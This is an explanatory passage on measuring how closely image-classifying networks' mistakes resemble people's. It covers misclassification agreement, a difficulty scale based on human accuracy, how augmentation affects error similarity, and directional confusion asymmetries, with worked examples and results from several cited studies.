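In the earlier example, a person and a network classified 160 images and both missed 24 of them, for a kappa of 0.16. Suppose those 24 images all show birds or elephants, and both observers called every one a dog, a cat or a bear. The table shows how many images received each combination of answers.

| | Network: dog | Network: cat | Network: bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
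| Person: dog | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Person: cat | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Person: bear | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

They gave the same wrong answer on 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 pictures. If they had given different wrong answers on all 24, kappa would still be 0.16.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) introduces misclassification agreement to distinguish such cases, and compares it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who fail the same questions may have little in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

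Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It is again Cohen's kappa, but applied to the categories they chose:

misclassification agreement = (share of identical answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

In the example, each observer answered "dog" on half of the pictures and "cat" and "bear" on a quarter each. If their answers were unrelated, they would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375 of the pictures. They actually matched on 15/24 = 0.625, so misclassification agreement is (0.625 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.4.

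The correction for chance matters when a network gives the same answer whenever it fails. If the network had called all 24 pictures dogs, it would have matched the person on 12 of them. The number of matches expected by chance is also 12, so the score would be 0.

Misclassification agreement is noisy because it uses only the images that both observers get wrong, which leaves out most of them. With 24 shared errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the example is about 0.1 to 0.7 by a standard large-sample formula. If two observers are each right on 90 percent of 160 images and their errors are unrelated, they would share only one or two errors.

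A positive score also doesn't prove that the same details in a picture misled both observers. If both tend to call any cat a dog and any truck a car, they will agree more often than the formula's expected rate, even if their answers don't depend on anything in the individual pictures.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for every pair of observers on 14 of the 17 datasets in the model-vs-human benchmark. Many pairs had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. Other pairs showed the reverse, mostly where accuracy was high. On both measures, the most similar pairs were two networks, and person-network pairs tended to be the least similar.

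Networks can make different mistakes from people even when they are trained on people's mistaken labels. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used three sets of labels that people had given to undistorted CIFAR-10 pictures, with 17 to 18 percent of the labels wrong in each set. Networks trained on such labels with 13 different methods were more accurate than the people. Their wrong answers tended to match each other's but differ from people's. However, most of the methods were designed to resist mistaken labels, so the result does not show that networks cannot learn human errors.

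### A difficulty scale based on people

Comparing wrong answers across distortions requires a common measure of difficulty, because settings such as a blur of 5 pixels and a contrast of 5 percent don't show which image is harder to recognise. In 2026, Xu and colleagues therefore ranked 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength, by how much they lowered people's accuracy.

Accuracy is awkward to use directly because it cannot rise above 100 percent. The researchers converted each person's accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. They then calculated

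difficulty score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images,

where the spread is the standard deviation of people's log-odds. On undistorted images, the average was 2.14, equivalent to about 89 percent accuracy, and the spread was 0.28. A condition where everyone got 75 percent right would score about −3.7, one at 50 percent would score −7.6, and one at chance would score about −17.

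The researchers fitted bell curves to the distribution of these scores. Four curves fit best, so they used those to divide the conditions into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | People's accuracy | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to that on undistorted images | Too few errors for a useful comparison of wrong answers |
| Mild (near-OOD) | Moderately lower | Similar error consistency across distortions, fairly high misclassification agreement |
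| Severe (far-OOD) | Much lower | Both measures lower, especially misclassification agreement |
| Extreme (extreme-OOD) | At chance | Almost none on either measure |

The scale can group images that look nothing alike. For example, one setting each of blur, high-pass filtering and eidolon scrambling reduced accuracy by similar amounts. People's typical confusions between categories also depended more on the level of difficulty than on the type of distortion, although the researchers caution that this may be partly because there were few errors at the easier levels.

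Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion often makes an object look like one particular other thing, so several people give the same wrong answer. A severe distortion leaves fewer clues, so people's guesses differ more. Low-contrast images fit this account well. At 5 percent contrast, people agreed unusually well on which images they could recognise, but agreed much less on what the others showed.

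The two measures also gave different results under mild distortion. Uniform noise and blur produced similar error consistency between people, but misclassification agreement was much higher for noise. One of the eidolon distortions produced fairly low error consistency but very high misclassification agreement. A network's score on one measure is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other.

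### Why leave out images that nobody can recognise?

People performed at chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, including the lowest contrast, the strongest blur and the strongest uniform noise. These conditions make up the extreme level, which Xu and colleagues exclude when they compare networks with people.

Suppose two people guess at random on 160 such images. Each will be right on about 10, and both will be wrong on about 141. Their raw agreement will be about 88 percent, but both error consistency and misclassification agreement will be close to 0, because their answers don't depend on the images. For the same reason, we can't expect a network to agree with their guesses.

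Including these conditions would make networks look less human than they are, because it would pull every average towards 0 even though people agree with each other no more than networks agree with them here. It would also distort any score that divides a network's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other, because the divisor would be close to 0.

The model-vs-human benchmark's main scores already leave out the hardest levels, which avoids most of this problem. The criticism applies more to studies that combine all strengths of a distortion, and Xu and colleagues say their own 2024 study did this.

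### Which networks fail most like people?

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models in three groups: 13 convolutional networks, nine other models (mostly vision transformers), and nine vision-language models. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, both of which learned from pictures paired with text.

For each model and condition, the researchers averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. For each distortion, the researchers used one representative condition at the mild level and one at the severe level.

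Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. Under mild distortion, they and the convolutional networks both had higher ratios than the vision transformers. Under severe distortion, the transformers did about as well as the vision-language models, and both did better than the convolutional networks. (A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all agree on this one.)

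The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell close to 0 on heavily blurred and noisy images, though the networks remained competitive at low contrast. Vision-language models had very high error consistency on heavily blurred images, and relatively high misclassification agreement on stylized and phase-noise images.

Differences in accuracy may partly explain the reversal, because a network's maximum kappa falls as its accuracy moves away from people's in either direction. The transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks, so they could have exceeded people's accuracy by too much under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, the convolutional networks would have fallen too far below people's accuracy, since they struggled with heavy blur.

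Misclassification agreement does not have this limit, because it is calculated only from images that both observers get wrong. It would be a useful check on the reversal, but the main ranking combines it with error consistency.

Overall, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, several came close on misclassification agreement alone, so some false resemblances lead both people and networks to the same wrong answers.

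These results compare network designs and training data, not robustness training. The groups differ in both. The convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections.

### Augmentation can make the wrong answers less human

One experiment, in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), compared the wrong answers of a ResNet and a vision transformer before and after data augmentation. Both networks had already learned from a large version of ImageNet. The researchers trained them further on photographs altered by rotation, blanked-out rectangles, edge filtering, blur, colour changes and noise, then tested them on cue-conflict images.

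With 16 categories, there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible confusions, such as calling a cat a dog. The researchers calculated the share of errors that each confusion accounted for, then measured the distance between people's shares and each network's. A distance of 0 would mean that every confusion made up the same share of errors for both.

Even before the extra training, the vision transformers had higher error consistency with people than the ResNet, but their pattern of confusions was further from people's. The two measures were not correlated across the models tested.

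After augmentation, the ResNet relied more on shape, as people do, but its error consistency with people fell and its confusions became less like theirs. Both drops in similarity were statistically significant. The transformer also relied more on shape, but its similarity to people did not change significantly on either measure.

This is direct evidence that augmentation can increase shape bias without making errors more like people's. The evidence is narrow, because the researchers augmented only one network of each design and tested them on a single kind of image. They also mixed the alterations together, so we can't tell whether noise, blur or something else caused the ResNet's decline.

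### Confusions have a direction

A person or network may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Psychologists have found similar imbalances in human judgements. For example, an ellipse seems more like a circle than a circle seems like an ellipse. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) tested whether people and networks have the same kind of imbalance in their errors.

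The researchers used the 2018 data from Geirhos and colleagues, in which each person saw a different selection of images. Measuring misclassification agreement requires two observers to judge the same images, but comparing their confusions between categories does not. For each pair of categories, the researchers compared how often an observer made the confusion in each direction. If someone labels 10 percent of cat images as dogs and 4 percent of dog images as cats, the difference is 0.06.

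They summarised the 120 possible pairs of categories with two numbers:

- **Breadth** is the share of pairs that the observer confuses more often in one direction than in the other.
- **Strength** is the average size of the difference among those pairs.

They also calculated a score for overall asymmetry. It is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions, and about 1.41, its maximum, if every confusion goes only one way. The table compares people with three ordinary convolutional networks and with two groups of networks that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on distorted images.

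| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Overall asymmetry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 | 1.044 | 56% |
| Ordinary networks | 0.446 to 0.457 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 1.32 to 1.34 | 50 to 52% |
| Trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 | 1.022 | 79% |
| Trained on noise mixtures | 0.583 | 0.025 | 1.007 | 78% |

People had small imbalances across many pairs of categories. The ordinary networks had much larger imbalances across fewer pairs, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

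The ordinary networks' errors tended to fall into a few categories. The most frequent wrong answer accounted for 41 to 45 percent of their errors, compared with 18 percent for people. That answer also changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 answered "dog" too often on one set of eidolon images, "dog" and "keyboard" on noisy images, and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" after high-pass filtering.

### What training on distortions changed

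Both groups of distortion-trained networks had an overall asymmetry statistically indistinguishable from people's. But the pattern was different, since the networks' breadth and strength were both lower. Caglar and colleagues conclude that robustness training made the networks' imbalances weak, like people's, but narrow rather than broad.

The difference in accuracy makes this conclusion less certain. An observer who makes fewer errors has fewer chances to confuse a pair of categories and less room for large imbalances. People made about twice as many errors as the distortion-trained networks, so the networks would probably have had lower breadth and strength even if they shared people's underlying tendencies.

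A rough calculation from the group averages allows for this. Multiplying breadth, strength and the 120 pairs gives the total imbalance. Dividing that by the total error rate across the 16 categories gives about 50 percent for people, 54 percent for networks trained on one distortion, 49 percent for those trained on noise mixtures, and over 80 percent for the ordinary networks. By this measure, the distortion-trained networks were much closer to people than the ordinary ones.

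Their strength was also within the range for individual people, 0.024 to 0.043. Their most frequent wrong answer accounted for about 15 percent of their errors, slightly less than for people. Training on distortions therefore seems to have largely stopped errors from concentrating in a few categories, even if the remaining pattern of errors differs from that of people.

This improvement may depend on testing networks on distortions they saw in training. The networks each trained on one distortion averaged 79 percent accuracy, but in 2018 such networks usually failed on distortions they had not seen, so the average probably comes mostly from tests on the distortion each network had trained on. Another, much larger group of distortion-trained networks averaged only 48 percent accuracy. Its overall asymmetry was 1.210, still significantly above the human level, and its most common wrong answer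 made up 38 percent of its errors.

A network could match people exactly in breadth and strength and still give different wrong answers. One observer might confuse cats with dogs and another might confuse trucks with ovens, yet both could have the same scores. The measures can only reveal differences in how errors are organised.

### High error consistency with different confusions

Caglar and colleagues also tested newer models on the model-vs-human benchmark. Each condition had too few trials to estimate breadth and strength reliably, so they pooled the trials from all intensities of each distortion. The table shows results for people and six groups of models.

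| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Overall asymmetry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.022 | 0.882 | 62% |
| Trained with stylized images | 0.648 | 0.055 | 1.223 | 62% |
| BiT-M | 0.578 | 0.050 | 1.238 | 67% |
| Trained without labels | 0.548 | 0.064 | 1.297 | 65% |
| Vision transformers, including CLIP | 0.469 | 0.059 | 1.325 | 71% |
| SWSL and Noisy Student | 0.451 | 0.060 | 1.333 | 70% |
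| BagNets | 0.720 | 0.090 | 1.283 | 39% |

The researchers describe a set of models, including CLIP, BiT-M and SWSL, as the benchmark's most human-like on error consistency. The models' average breadth was 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people, and their overall asymmetry was 1.302, compared with 0.882 for people. CLIP had the highest error consistency in the 2021 ranking, but the set also includes Noisy Student, which had one of the lowest. The averages are therefore not limited to models with human-like error consistency.

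Training with stylized images, which makes texture less useful, did not produce human-like confusions either. The two networks in that group were as accurate as people on average, so unequal accuracy cannot explain why their confusions had lower breadth and more than twice the strength of people's.

Unequal amounts of data might explain part of it. The pooled data contain about 308 trials per category for people but 77 for each model. Breadth counts any difference, however small, so more trials reveal more unbalanced pairs. The smallest possible imbalance is about 0.013 with 77 trials and about 0.003 with 308. The smaller sample therefore lowers the models' breadth and tends to raise their strength.

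The number of responses can greatly affect breadth. In the 2018 data, when Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human responses to the number one person had given, breadth fell to 0.33, close to the typical individual value of 0.32. Comparing each model with 77 randomly chosen human trials per category would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

High breadth alone is not evidence of human-like vision, because a model that makes many errors can also have it. BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image, had the breadth closest to people's but were right on only 39 percent of the images. Among the six groups of models, breadth mostly fell as accuracy rose.

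The difference in strength is better supported. In the 2018 data, every person had a lower strength than the ordinary networks, even though each person had far fewer trials than the pooled group. Regrouping the 16 categories into eight also did not change the direction of the differences between people and networks, including in all 50 random groupings the researchers tried.

The evidence from people is thin, however. The 2018 comparison used 81 sets of human responses and 1,569 sets of network responses, each covering one condition, and the analysis of individuals included only five or six people. All the human data use the same 16 categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, three networks also made more concentrated errors than a simulation that spread errors widely, but there were no human answers for comparison.

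Caglar and colleagues list adversarially trained networks as future work. The benchmark already includes the category each person clicked, so researchers could calculate misclassification agreement for these networks without collecting new human data. They could do the same for OpenCLIP with and without blurred images, to see whether the blur that raised its error consistency also made it give the same wrong answers as people.
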